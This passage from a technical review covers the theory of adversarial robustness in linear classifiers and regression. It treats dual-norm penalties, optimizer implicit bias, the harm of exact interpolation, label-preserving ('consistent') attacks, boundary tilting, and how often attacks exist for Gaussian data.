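to the complexity. The factor with d is the largest possible ratio of the ℓp* norm to the ℓr norm. Against an ℓ∞ attack, it is √d if training limits the ℓ2 norm, or 55 for CIFAR-10 images, and 1 if training limits the ℓ1 norm. Both papers therefore advised penalizing the dual norm of the attack.

But the limit W has to be large enough to allow a good classifier, and that depends on the norm as well. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out what this means for ℓ∞ attacks. If all d target weights are about 1, their ℓ1 norm is √d times their ℓ2 norm, which cancels the advantage of the ℓ1 penalty. Their bounds favour different penalties depending on whether the target weights and the inputs are sparse (mostly zeros) or dense:

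| Target weights | Inputs | Better penalty without an attack | Better penalty under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | ℓ2, slightly | Similar |
| Sparse | Dense | ℓ1 | ℓ1 |
| Dense | Sparse | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | ℓ1 |

Bounds like these can be loose. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the exact errors for normally distributed inputs, in the limit where the number of examples n and the dimension d both grow with n/d fixed. They combined adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks with a separate penalty λΣ|wi|^r and tuned λ for each r. The ℓ1 penalty (r = 1) gave a lower robust error than the ℓ2 penalty (r = 2) when the attack budget was large and data were scarce. Over the budgets and data ratios that they plotted, ℓ1 was better by up to about 10 percentage points and ℓ2 by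 up to about 4. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed with the theory.

The ℓ1 penalty does better because it gives a lower boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one. For a given alignment with the target weights, this error grows with the ratio ‖w‖1/‖w‖2, which is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (½, ½, ½, ½). As n/d went to zero, the boundary error vanished under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalty. With so few examples, however, no method learns much about the target, so the ordinary error is close to 50% and even the ℓ1 classifier is hardly better than guessing.

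With as many examples as dimensions, the best value of r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grew. So the dual norm, r = 1, is the right penalty in this model only when the attack is strong enough. In their paper on consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues write that a small dual norm also limits attacks that leave the target's score unchanged.

### Ellipsoidal attacks

If the attacker must keep δᵀA⁻¹δ at or below ε², the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε√(wᵀAw). The matching penalty is wᵀAw, which most heavily penalizes weights in the directions where the attacker can perturb the input most. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues compared it with a plain ℓ2 penalty and with the mismatched penalty wᵀA⁻¹w. The matching penalty gave the lowest robust error at each of the three budgets they tested, and its advantage grew with the budget.

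Tanner and colleagues asked whether the ellipsoid used in training should be the one the attacker will use. The choice makes little difference when all features are alike and data are plentiful. Adversarial training then changes the ordinary and robust errors by at most a constant divided by n/d, because the extra term shrinks the weights equally in all directions.

The shape of the defence starts to matter when features differ. Tanner and colleagues set up two groups of features equally useful for predicting the label, but one group was easier to attack. The attacker treated both groups alike. Shifting the defence towards the fragile group lowered the boundary error and raised the ordinary error. For small enough attack budgets, the boundary error falls by more than the ordinary error rises, so a defence that doesn't match the attack can beat one that does. A uniform defence still did well,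 because it has the most effect on fragile features, which have the smallest margins. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, Tanner and colleagues found two effective defences, one uniform and one that gave more protection to directions in which the images vary less.

The effect of the training budget also depended on the direction of the attack relative to the target weights. When the attack was strongest in directions perpendicular to the target weights, a large enough training budget eliminated the boundary error, and the robust error kept falling as the training budget rose. A classifier can ignore these directions without losing any information about the label. When the attack was strongest along the target weights, defending against it meant giving up useful information, and the robust error was lowest at an intermediate training budget.

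### How the optimizer affects robustness

When many weight vectors classify every training example correctly under attack, scaling up any of them drives the adversarial loss to zero. The direction that training approaches then depends on the optimizer. Tsilivis and colleagues studied steepest descent, a family of methods that choose each step to reduce the loss fastest for its size. Measuring the step in ℓ2 gives ordinary gradient descent, and measuring it in ℓ1 gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time.

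They proved that, with the exponential loss and very small steps, steepest descent in the ℓr norm approaches the direction of the solution to

$$\min_w\|w\|_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ge 1\ \text{for all } i$$

Gradient descent therefore acts as if it had an ℓ2 penalty, even when the attack is in ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 penalty would be better.

On the two-example training set from before, coordinate descent against an ℓ∞ attack leads to (1, 0, 0, 0) for any budget ε below 1, with an ℓ∞ margin of 1. Gradient descent leads to weights proportional to the entries of x after subtracting ε from each and replacing negative results with zero. With ε = 0.2 this is (6, 1, 1, 1), which has an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.78. Both classifiers withstand the budget they were trained for, but the second tolerates smaller differences between new inputs and the training examples. When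 ε is at least ⅓, gradient descent also leads to (1, 0, 0, 0). In general, the choice of optimizer matters less as ε approaches the largest budget that any classifier can withstand on the training data, because at that budget every method in the family reaches the same solution.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with ℓ∞ attacks. They measured the generalization gap, accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. With dense inputs and dense target weights, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The bounds implied roughly equal results here, so they understated the benefit of coordinate descent. With dense target weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage,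 as the bounds predicted.

Changing how the weights are parameterized can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Suppose each weight is wi = ui² − vi², and gradient descent adjusts u and v. The classifier is still linear and can represent the same functions. But the smallest value of ui² + vi² that produces a given wi is |wi|, so a small ℓ2 norm for u and v means a small ℓ1 norm for w. In the simulations, gradient descent on u and v also generalized much better under ℓ∞ attack than gradient descent on w. The proof is weaker here because it shows only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum.

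For neural networks, nobody has a comparable formula for which optimizer suits which attack. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST 2s and 7s, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, until they withstood every attack on the training images. On new images, networks trained with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, had robust accuracy 4.11 percentage points higher than those trained with gradient descent. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

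### Fitting noisy data exactly

A linear model with more weights than training examples can usually fit all of them exactly, including their noise. This can be harmless for ordinary prediction but is often harmful under attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, cite earlier work on linear regression in which the ordinary error of the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm went to zero while its error under attack grew without limit.

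One theorem covers every method that fits the training data exactly, linear or not. It assumes that each training value is a smooth function of the input plus random noise. An exact fit must pass through every noisy value, but it can do this with spikes so narrow that a new input almost never lands on one. An attacker can move the input onto a spike, so the extra squared error is about the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach.

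With n training points in d dimensions and an attack radius r, the number of points within reach is roughly proportional to nr^d. While this number is small, the extra error is proportional to it. Once the number reaches about 1, the error no longer goes to zero as n grows. Beyond that, the error increases with the logarithm of nr^d, and always predicting zero would eventually be better. More training data then makes an exact fit less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". A method that may miss each training value by a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n) avoids this problem because it doesn't have to follow even the largest noise. It can be as robust as any other method, up to a constant factor.

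Peng and Yang tried this with 80 noisy values of the function x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2. With a radius of 0.05, the attacker can reach two training points on average. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions:

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which smooths out the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
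| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that fits every value exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Value of the nearest training point | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods have the same error without an attack, because they differ only at the training points. The network's result varied a lot between repetitions, with a reported standard error of 2.155 under attack.

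Peng and Yang suggest that exact fitting may be a key reason why deep networks are fragile. Their theorem gives little support for this in the case of photographs, because it requires a training point within the attacker's reach. If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 were spread evenly over the cube of possible images, as the theorem roughly assumes, the expected number within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of a new image would be less than 10^−3000. Real images lie closer together than that, but the theorem doesn't establish how much closer they must be for exact fitting to matter.

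## When an attack can leave the true label unchanged

The robust error also counts attacks that change the true label, so even a classifier that matches the true rule fails on every input within ε of the boundary. Vilucchio and colleagues exclude these attacks by adding a condition on the true rule.

### Consistent and inconsistent attacks

In this setting, a target rule gives each input a score that determines the true label or its probability, and a model trained on examples predicts the label. A perturbation δ within the budget is a consistent attack on x if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the target's score unchanged. If it changes both, the attack is inconsistent.

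For a linear target with score t·x, a perturbation δ leaves the score unchanged exactly when t·δ = 0. An attacker who must keep the score fixed can therefore move the input only parallel to the target's boundary. The permitted perturbations form a flat slice through the centre of the norm ball, with one dimension fewer than the ball.

A change from a wrong prediction to a right one also meets this definition, so the existence of a consistent attack doesn't by itself mean that the model does worse. The consistent robust error counts only the harmful cases:

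$$E^{\mathrm{cns}}_{\mathrm{rob}}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\ t\cdot\delta=0}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

Like the robust error, the consistent robust error includes inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies after a consistent attack. The consistent robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the consistent boundary error, and it is never larger than the robust error.

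If the target's labels contain no randomness, a consistent attack on a correctly classified input always ends at an input that the model would get wrong even if nobody had tampered with it. Gilmer and colleagues found errors of the same kind by searching on concentric spheres.

### The existence condition

The perturbations with t·δ = 0 form a subspace, and the vectors orthogonal to all of them are the multiples of t. The formula for attacks confined to a subspace therefore applies directly. A consistent attack exists exactly when

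$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\nu}\|w-\nu t\|_{p^*}\ge|w\cdot x|$$

where ν ranges over all numbers. (As before, equality only brings the score to zero.) Setting ν = 0 gives back the dual norm of w, so the minimum can't exceed the unrestricted attacker's ‖w‖p*.

If w is a multiple of t, the minimum is zero and no budget is enough, because moving parallel to the target's boundary never changes the model's answer. This is true even for a negative multiple, where the model gets every input wrong. For any other w, the minimum is positive, and every input has a consistent attack once the budget is large enough.

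For a given budget, the inputs that a consistent attack can succeed on form a slab on both sides of the model's boundary. An input's position relative to the target's boundary does not affect whether such an attack exists.

### A worked example

In one example, the target is the sum of three features, so t = (1, 1, 1), and a model with weights w = (5, 1, 0) gives an input a score of 1. The entries of a consistent perturbation must sum to zero, so the best ν is again the median of the weights for ℓ∞, their mean for ℓ2 and the midpoint of their range for ℓ1.

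| Attack norm | Smallest unrestricted budget | Best ν | Dual norm of w − νt | Smallest consistent budget | Consistent perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) |
| ℓ2 | 1/√26 ≈ 0.196 | 2 | √14 ≈ 3.74 | 0.267 | (−0.214, 0.071, 0.143) |
| ℓ1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) |

The unrestricted ℓ∞ attacker lowers the first two features by 1/6 each, which reduces the target's score by 1/3. The third feature has no weight in the model, so the attacker can raise it without changing the model's output, but only by 1/6, which restores half of the reduction in the target's score. The consistent attacker instead leaves the second feature alone and offsets the change in the first with a change in the third.

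Let ρ be the smallest dual norm of w − νt over ν, divided by the dual norm of w. In the example, ρ is 0.83 for ℓ∞, 0.73 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1. A consistent attacker with budget ε succeeds on exactly the same inputs as an unrestricted attacker with budget ρε, so the consistent robust error at ε equals the robust error at ρε. Vilucchio and colleagues state this equality for normally distributed inputs, but it holds for any input distribution.

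### Why projecting the weights first can go wrong

Removing w's component along t and taking the dual norm of the remainder can give the wrong threshold. In the example, w·t = 6 and t·t = 3, so the component along t is (2, 2, 2) and the remainder is (3, −1, −2). The remainder's ℓ1 norm is 6 instead of the correct 5. This would put the ℓ∞ threshold at 1/6, the same as if the attacker did not have to keep the target's score fixed.

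This answer comes from the perturbation (−1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which follows the signs of the remainder. Its entries sum to 1/6, so it isn't consistent, and it lowers the model's score by only 2/3. For the ℓ1 attacker, the shortcut gives 3 instead of 2.5.

The shortcut never underestimates the correct value, but it can greatly overestimate it. For w = (1, 0, 0) and the same target, it gives 4/3, which is more than the dual norm of w and would mean the restricted attacker is stronger than the unrestricted one. With 100 features, target weights (10, 1, …, 1) and a model that uses only the first feature, it gives about 5.5 when the correct value is 1.

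The shortcut is exact in ℓ2 because the projection is the multiple of t nearest to w in the ℓ2 norm. In other norms, a different multiple is usually nearer. Vilucchio and colleagues point out exceptions, such as a target that depends on a single feature, which the consistent attacker can't change. Subtracting a multiple of such a t changes only one entry of w, and setting that entry to zero is best in every norm. The shortcut is also exact when t gives equal weight to two features and none to the rest, because the mean of two numbers is also a median and the midpoint of their range.

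In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) use the projected form to study ℓ∞ attacks. The form is correct there because their target is (1, 0, …, 0).

### How much alignment protects a model

In ℓ2, the smallest norm of w − νt is ‖w‖2 sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and t. The consistent attacker therefore needs 1/sin θ times the unrestricted budget. The two budgets are equal at 90 degrees, but the consistent attacker needs twice as much at 30 degrees and about 5.8 times as much at 10 degrees.

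The ℓ2 budget rises this much because the attacker cannot use the direction of t, and in a well-trained model most of w lies in that direction. Losing a random dimension out of 3,072 would raise the budget by only about 0.016%.

Vilucchio and colleagues write that a stronger overlap between model and target forces the attacker to use a stronger attack. For ℓ2 this is right, but in other norms it can fail. Suppose a target gives equal weight to 100 independent features with variance 1. One model has a weight of 11 on the first feature and 1 on the others, and makes an angle of 42 degrees with the target. Another has weights of 1.2 on half of the features and 0.8 on the other half, and makes an angle of only 11 degrees. For an input with a typical score, the consistent budgets are:

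| Model | Angle to the target | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight far too large | 42° | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| All weights slightly off | 11° | 5.10 | 0.51 |

The better-aligned model is harder to attack in ℓ2 but easier to attack in ℓ∞, because its small errors are spread over every feature and an ℓ∞ attacker can use all of them at once.

Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish misalignment caused by the training method, which better tuning can reduce, from misalignment caused by having too few examples, which remains however well one trains. If the target weights follow a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimate of their direction has some error at any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, and this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the ratio. When the weights are sparse or come from a discrete set, exact recovery may become possible beyond a critical amount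 of data, and consistent attacks can then disappear.

### An unchanged score and an unchanged label

The definition is stricter than necessary for preserving the label. A perturbation that leaves the target's score unchanged also leaves the label unchanged, but the score can fall without changing the label, just as a panda can look a little less like a panda and still be one. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the damage that label-preserving attacks can do, and the robust error is an upper bound.

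For linear rules, one can work out the label-preserving case exactly. Suppose the model is right about x and both scores are positive. The attacker may now raise the target's score freely and lower it by anything less than t·x. For any ν ≥ 0, the drop in the model's score is

$$-w\cdot\delta=-(w-\nu t)\cdot\delta-\nu\,t\cdot\delta\le\varepsilon\|w-\nu t\|_{p^*}+\nu\,(t\cdot x)$$

By convex duality, the best ν makes this bound tight. Up to ties at zero, a label-preserving attack exists when

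$$\min_{\nu\ge0}\big(\varepsilon\|w-\nu t\|_{p^*}+\nu\,(t\cdot x)\big)\ge w\cdot x$$

If t·x is large, the disadvantage of any positive ν outweighs its benefit, so ν = 0 is best and the threshold is the unrestricted one. As t·x falls to zero, the second term vanishes, and the threshold becomes the consistent one if the model is positively aligned with the target, as in the example.

In the running example under an ℓ∞ attack, the input (0, 1, 2) has a model score of 1 and a target score of 3. A budget of 1/6 can lower the target score by at most 1/2, so the true label cannot change and the attacker can use the unrestricted attack. The consistent threshold of 0.2 is 20% more than this input requires. The input (0.2, 0, −0.1) also has a model score of 1, but its target score is only 0.1. Here the attacker needs a budget of 0.18 and the perturbation (−0.18, −0.1, 0.18), which lowers the target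 score to 0.

As a next step, Vilucchio and colleagues propose loosening their definition so that the target's score may change by a small amount η in either direction. For linear rules, the formula above covers this case if we replace t·x with η, allow ν to be negative as well, and use |ν| in the second term.

The gap between the two bounds depends on how many true labels the attacker could change. In Donhauser and colleagues' simulations, unrestricted ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1 could change about 8% of them. The true label there depends only on the sign of the first feature, which follows a standard normal distribution and so falls within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. For the other 92% of inputs, no perturbation in the ball can change the label, so the robust error is already the right measure and the consistent error may undercount.

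A target that gives equal weight to all 8,000 features in one of the simulations would lead to the opposite conclusion. The same budget could move its score by 800, while the score's typical magnitude is about 89. An attacker could change nearly every true label, so we would learn little about the model from its unrestricted robust error.

Labels can also be partly random, for example when the target's score only sets the probability of each class. If an attack leaves the score unchanged, the class probabilities also stay the same, though two labels drawn from them may still differ. Vilucchio and colleagues regard preserving these probabilities as the natural statistical counterpart of preserving a label.

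### Other definitions of a label-preserving attack

Before this definition, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) used the word "consistent" in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* to describe a whole set of perturbations. The set is consistent if every perturbed input has the same distribution of labels as the original. Their examples include small rotations, flips and brightness changes for images, and replacing words with synonyms for text.

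Whether the older condition is equivalent to an unchanged score depends on how the label relates to the score. If the probability of a label rises strictly with the score, as in logistic regression, the two conditions are equivalent. If the label depends only on the sign of the score, the older condition is weaker, because it allows any change that keeps the sign. Raghunathan and colleagues proved their results for regression without noise, where the label is the score itself, so the two conditions are also equivalent there.

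They used the definition to study training and found that adding consistent perturbations to the training data can increase the error on ordinary inputs. In their three-feature example, the target weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the value 1. The weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit this input are (0, 0, 1). When the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), which also has the value 1, is added, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1). These are closer to the target in direction, at 30 degrees instead of 45, and a consistent attacker gains less from each unit of ℓ2 budget. But they also put weight on the second feature, which the target ignores. If that feature's variance is more than three times the first feature's, the squared error on ordinary inputs increases.

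Donhauser and colleagues define a consistent perturbation in words as one that doesn't change the true label. For linear models they enforce this by requiring t·δ = 0, which is the stricter condition, and so their perturbation set is the same as that of Vilucchio and colleagues. In regression with independent, normally distributed features and ‖t‖2 = 1, the worst-case squared error under consistent ℓ2 attacks depends on how far w misses the target along t (a) and across it (b):

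$$a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

Without an attack, the error is a² + b², so misses along t (a) and across t (b) count equally. Under an attack with ε = 0.4, a miss of 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 if it is along t and about 0.45 if it is across t. When there are many more features than examples, a moderate ridge penalty reduces b faster than it increases a. The group gives this as the reason such a penalty helps under attack even when the training data contain no noise.

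Their paper also shows a practical problem with the definition, which is that training on consistent perturbations requires knowing which changes leave the target's score unchanged. In linear regression, this amounts to already knowing the direction of t. Lacking this knowledge made little difference in their simulations of classification with ε = 0.1, where training on consistent perturbations and training on unrestricted ones led to similar robust errors.

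Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, list four definitions of a successful attack that earlier papers had used. Three of them differ in what they compare the model's answer with. Under the constrained-adversary loss, the attacker may use only perturbations that keep the true label. Under the true-label loss, the attacker may use any perturbation, but the model should give the label that is correct after the perturbation. Under the stability loss, the model should always give the original label. The robust error uses the stability loss. For two classes, the differences are:

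| True label after the attack | Model's answer after the attack | Constrained adversary | True label | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The other label | Success | Success | Success |
| Changed | The original label | No success | Success | No success |
| Changed | The new label | No success | No success | Success |

A classifier that still answered "goldfinch" after an attack had changed the image from a goldfinch to a pineapple would pass under the stability loss but fail under the true-label loss. The fourth definition, the incentive-aware loss, is the stability loss for an attacker who wants one particular answer. For example, only loan applicants who would be turned down have a reason to alter their applications.

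The definition of a successful attack can change the budget an attacker needs several times over. For the input (0.2, 0, −0.1) in the running example, an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 0.033 under the true-label loss, because a perturbation of that size can change the true label while the model's answer stays the same. The required budget is 0.167 under the stability loss, 0.18 under the constrained-adversary loss, and 0.2 if the score must stay unchanged.

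Balcan and colleagues note that a model safe under either the true-label loss or the stability loss is also safe under the constrained-adversary loss. All three losses agree if no perturbation in the set changes a true label, which researchers usually assume for small norm balls.

One can compute the stability loss from training data because it needs only the labels of the original inputs. The true-label and constrained-adversary losses need the true labels of perturbed inputs, and those inputs may not resemble any in the data. To check that the target's score is unchanged, one has to know the score itself as well as its sign.

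### Tilted boundaries

Ordinary accuracy depends on how the model and the target differ in the directions in which the data vary. A consistent attacker can use any direction parallel to the target's boundary, even one in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin (2016) based an explanation of adversarial examples on this difference in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, a decade before the exact condition for consistent attacks.

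Tanay and Griffin objected to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. Their counterexample uses 100 by 100 pixel images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To fool it, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey towards white, at which point the image belongs to the other class. If the target is the brightness of the right half, the classifier's weight vector w is a multiple of t and there are no consistent attacks.

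On this account, adversarial examples appear when the classifier's boundary tilts. Images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible inputs. A boundary can cross the sheet in the right place to separate the classes well, but tilt so far that it runs close to the sheet everywhere. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary.

Suppose the data vary with variance 1 along t and with variance one millionth along some direction z perpendicular to t. Tanay and Griffin calculate that, for normally distributed data, tilting the model's weights from 9 degrees to 81 degrees away from t, towards z, changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs. For an input at a distance of 1 from the target's boundary, with no component along z, the ℓ2 budgets change far more:

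| Angle between w and t | Unrestricted ℓ2 budget | Consistent ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.99 | 6.3 |
| 81° | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The consistent budget falls by a factor of 40, and a test on clean data would barely show the change. At 81 degrees, the attack moves the input almost entirely along z, where the data have a standard deviation of 0.001. A step of 0.16 is 160 times that, so the attacked input is unlike anything in the data.

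Tanay and Griffin, whose theory has no target weights, compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average image is closer. They measured the strength of adversarial examples by reflecting one class's average image across the boundary and checking whether it lands near the other class's average image or barely moves. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, this strength equals the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

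Tanay and Griffin's measure matches the condition for consistent attacks when the nearest-centroid weights are the target weights. If a class average lies at a distance r from the midpoint, the smallest consistent ℓ2 attack on it then has size r/tan θ, where θ is their strength. If the target weights point in a different direction, a classifier that matches them exactly has no consistent attacks, but Tanay and Griffin would still assign it adversarial examples, possibly strong ones.

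They allow for this by sorting adversarial examples into three types. Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself. Type 1 affects classifiers that tilt away from it by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does, so better accuracy can make up for the tilt. Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further, even though a less tilted classifier would be at least as accurate. In their experiments, weak regularization let a linear classifier tilt along directions of low variance to fit individual training examples, which produced strong type 2 examples. With very strong regularization, the classifier approached the nearest-centroid one.

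Tilting also shows a limit of any definition based on the true rule, which is that clean data may not determine the rule. Suppose the second of two features is zero in every input that ever occurs. The targets (1, 0) and (1, 1) then give every such input the same score, so a model with weights (1, 1) is perfect on all of them under either target. If the target is (1, 0), an attacker can flip the model's prediction by changing the second feature alone, and the attack is consistent. If the target is (1, 1), the same change is inconsistent, and the model has no consistent attacks at any budget. Since no amount of clean data can distinguish the two targets, someone has to decide the right answer for inputs that never occur.

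## How often label-preserving attacks exist for Gaussian data

An input has a consistent attack exactly when its score is at most εD in absolute value, where D is the smallest ℓp* norm of w − νt over all numbers ν. The fraction of inputs with a consistent attack is therefore the fraction whose scores are that close to zero. For normally distributed inputs, this fraction has a short formula.

### The existence probability

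Suppose x is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The score w·x is a weighted sum of the features, so it is also normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is s = √(wᵀΣw). Dividing the score by s gives a standard normal number, so

$$\Pr(\text{a consistent attack exists})=\Pr\big(|w\cdot x|\le\varepsilon D\big)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon D}{s}\Big)-1$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Vilucchio and colleagues derive this formula and find that it matches the share of simulated inputs that have a consistent attack. Rescaling w multiplies D and s by the same factor, so only the direction of w matters.

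Take an ℓ2 attacker and a model whose weights have a correlation of 0.5 with the target weights, which means an angle of 60 degrees. Then D is ‖w‖2 sin 60°, or 0.866‖w‖2. Give each of the d features a variance of 1/d, so that a typical input has an ℓ2 norm of about 1. The standard deviation of the score is then ‖w‖2/√d, and εD/s is 0.866ε√d. At ε = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Dimension d | εD/s | Inputs with a consistent attack | Inputs with any attack |
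|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 42% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.73 | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.48 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At d = 1,000, only about one input in 23 million has no consistent attack. The input's norm stays near 1 as d grows, but its typical distance from the model's boundary is about 1/√d. Forbidding any change in the target's score makes little difference to these percentages, because the model is so badly aligned with its target that an attacker can still change the model's score substantially without changing the target's.

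The effect of dimension depends on the norm. Suppose the target depends on a single feature and the model spreads the rest of its weight evenly over the other features. With d = 10 and ε = 0.2, a consistent ℓ∞ attack exists for 90% of inputs and a consistent ℓ1 attack for 14%. At d = 1,000, the ℓ∞ figure is nearly 100%, while the ℓ1 figure is still 14%.

### Why theorists shrink the budget

If almost every input has an attack once d is large, taking d to infinity can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one, so asymptotic studies shrink the budget ε as d grows. When the weights have typical size 1 and the features have variance 1/d, s stays near 1 while D grows as d^(1/p*). The probability that an attack exists then converges to a value between 0 and 1 only if ε shrinks as d^(−1/p*), which is 1/√d for ℓ2 and 1/d for ℓ∞. If ε shrinks more slowly, nearly every input eventually has an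 attack, and if it shrinks faster, almost none do.

The scaled budget is the part that stays fixed:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,d^{1/p^*}$$

In the ℓ2 example, ε must fall from 0.2 at d = 10 to 0.063 at d = 100 and 0.02 at d = 1,000 to keep the probability that an attack exists at 42%.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues use features with variance 1, which makes every input, and every matching budget, √d times larger. The ℓ2 budget then stays constant and the ℓ∞ budget falls as 1/√d, as for the random classifiers considered earlier. Both papers leave out ℓ1 attacks, whose strength depends on the largest entry of w − νt rather than on a sum over all entries, and with normally distributed weights that entry grows slowly with d.

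The shrinking budget is a mathematical convenience. It doesn't mean that attackers on larger inputs have less freedom.

### From existence to errors

The existence probability counts every prediction that a consistent attack can change, including wrong answers that become right. It is 61% for the model with correlation 0.5 and a scaled ℓ2 budget of 1 (for example, ε = 0.1 at d = 100). If the label is the sign of the target's score, with no noise, the 61% splits into 36% of inputs that can go from right to wrong and 25% that can go from wrong to right.

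The 36% is the consistent boundary error. The model gets another 33% of inputs wrong without an attack, so the consistent robust error is about 70%. This equals the robust error at the smaller budget ρε, where ρ = D/‖w‖p*.

The table gives the errors for noiseless labels, features of equal variance and a scaled ℓ2 budget of 1:

| Correlation of w with t | Ordinary error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
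|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 36.3% | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 22.4% | 36.8% | 68.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

A model that matches the target exactly still has a robust error of 68%, all of it from attacks that change the true label. Subtracting the ordinary error from the robust error gives the unrestricted boundary error, which rises from 34% to 68% as the model improves. By that measure alone, a model that guesses looks better than one that matches the target. The consistent boundary error has a milder form of the same problem. It is slightly higher at a correlation of 0.5 than at 0, because the better model has more correct predictions that an attack can change.

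Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that the consistent robust error is at least ρ times the robust error. At a correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.866, so the bound is 65%, and the actual value is 70%. The proof requires normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels, and the bound can fail for other input distributions. If a model is always right and every input lies at the same distance from the model's decision boundary, the robust error jumps from 0 to 100% at a single budget. Just above that budget, the consistent robust error can be 0 when ρ is 0.9.

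The consistent robust error also limits the harm from accidental changes to the inputs. Donhauser and colleagues point out that robustness to consistent perturbations implies robustness to a shift in the average input. For example, if a drifting sensor adds the same permitted perturbation to every input, the error rate can't exceed the consistent robust error.

### What training on more data does

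These examples took the correlation as given. For a trained classifier, it depends on the number of training examples n, the dimension d and the training method. Vilucchio and colleagues again let n and d grow with n/d fixed, and assume independent, normally distributed features of equal variance.

When training uses a ridge penalty, with or without ℓ2 adversarial training, each weight behaves in this limit like a fixed multiple of the corresponding target weight plus independent normal noise. The consistent attacker can use only the noise. If σ is its standard deviation and Z is a standard normal number, the largest change in the score tends to

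$$\varepsilon D\to\tilde\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\big(\mathbb{E}|Z|^{p^*}\big)^{1/p^*}$$

The last factor is 1 for an ℓ2 attack and √(2/π), or about 0.80, for an ℓ∞ attack. σ is the ℓ2 norm of the part of w orthogonal to t, divided by √d. So although projecting the weights first can give the wrong threshold in general, it gives the correct one in this limit for every norm the theory covers. Better alignment also helps against all of these attacks. In the earlier example where the better-aligned model was easier to attack in ℓ∞, the two models' errors had different structures, whereas here the errors are always the same kind of noise. After ℓ∞ adversarial training, the weights no longer have this simple form, and the minimum over ν has to be computed numerically.

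Vilucchio and colleagues compared the theory with ten simulations at d = 500 and found good agreement. For a model given ordinary training on as many examples as dimensions, a consistent ℓ2 attack needed a scaled budget of about 1 to change half of the predictions. At d = 500, this budget corresponds to ε = 0.045, or 4.5% of a typical input's norm.

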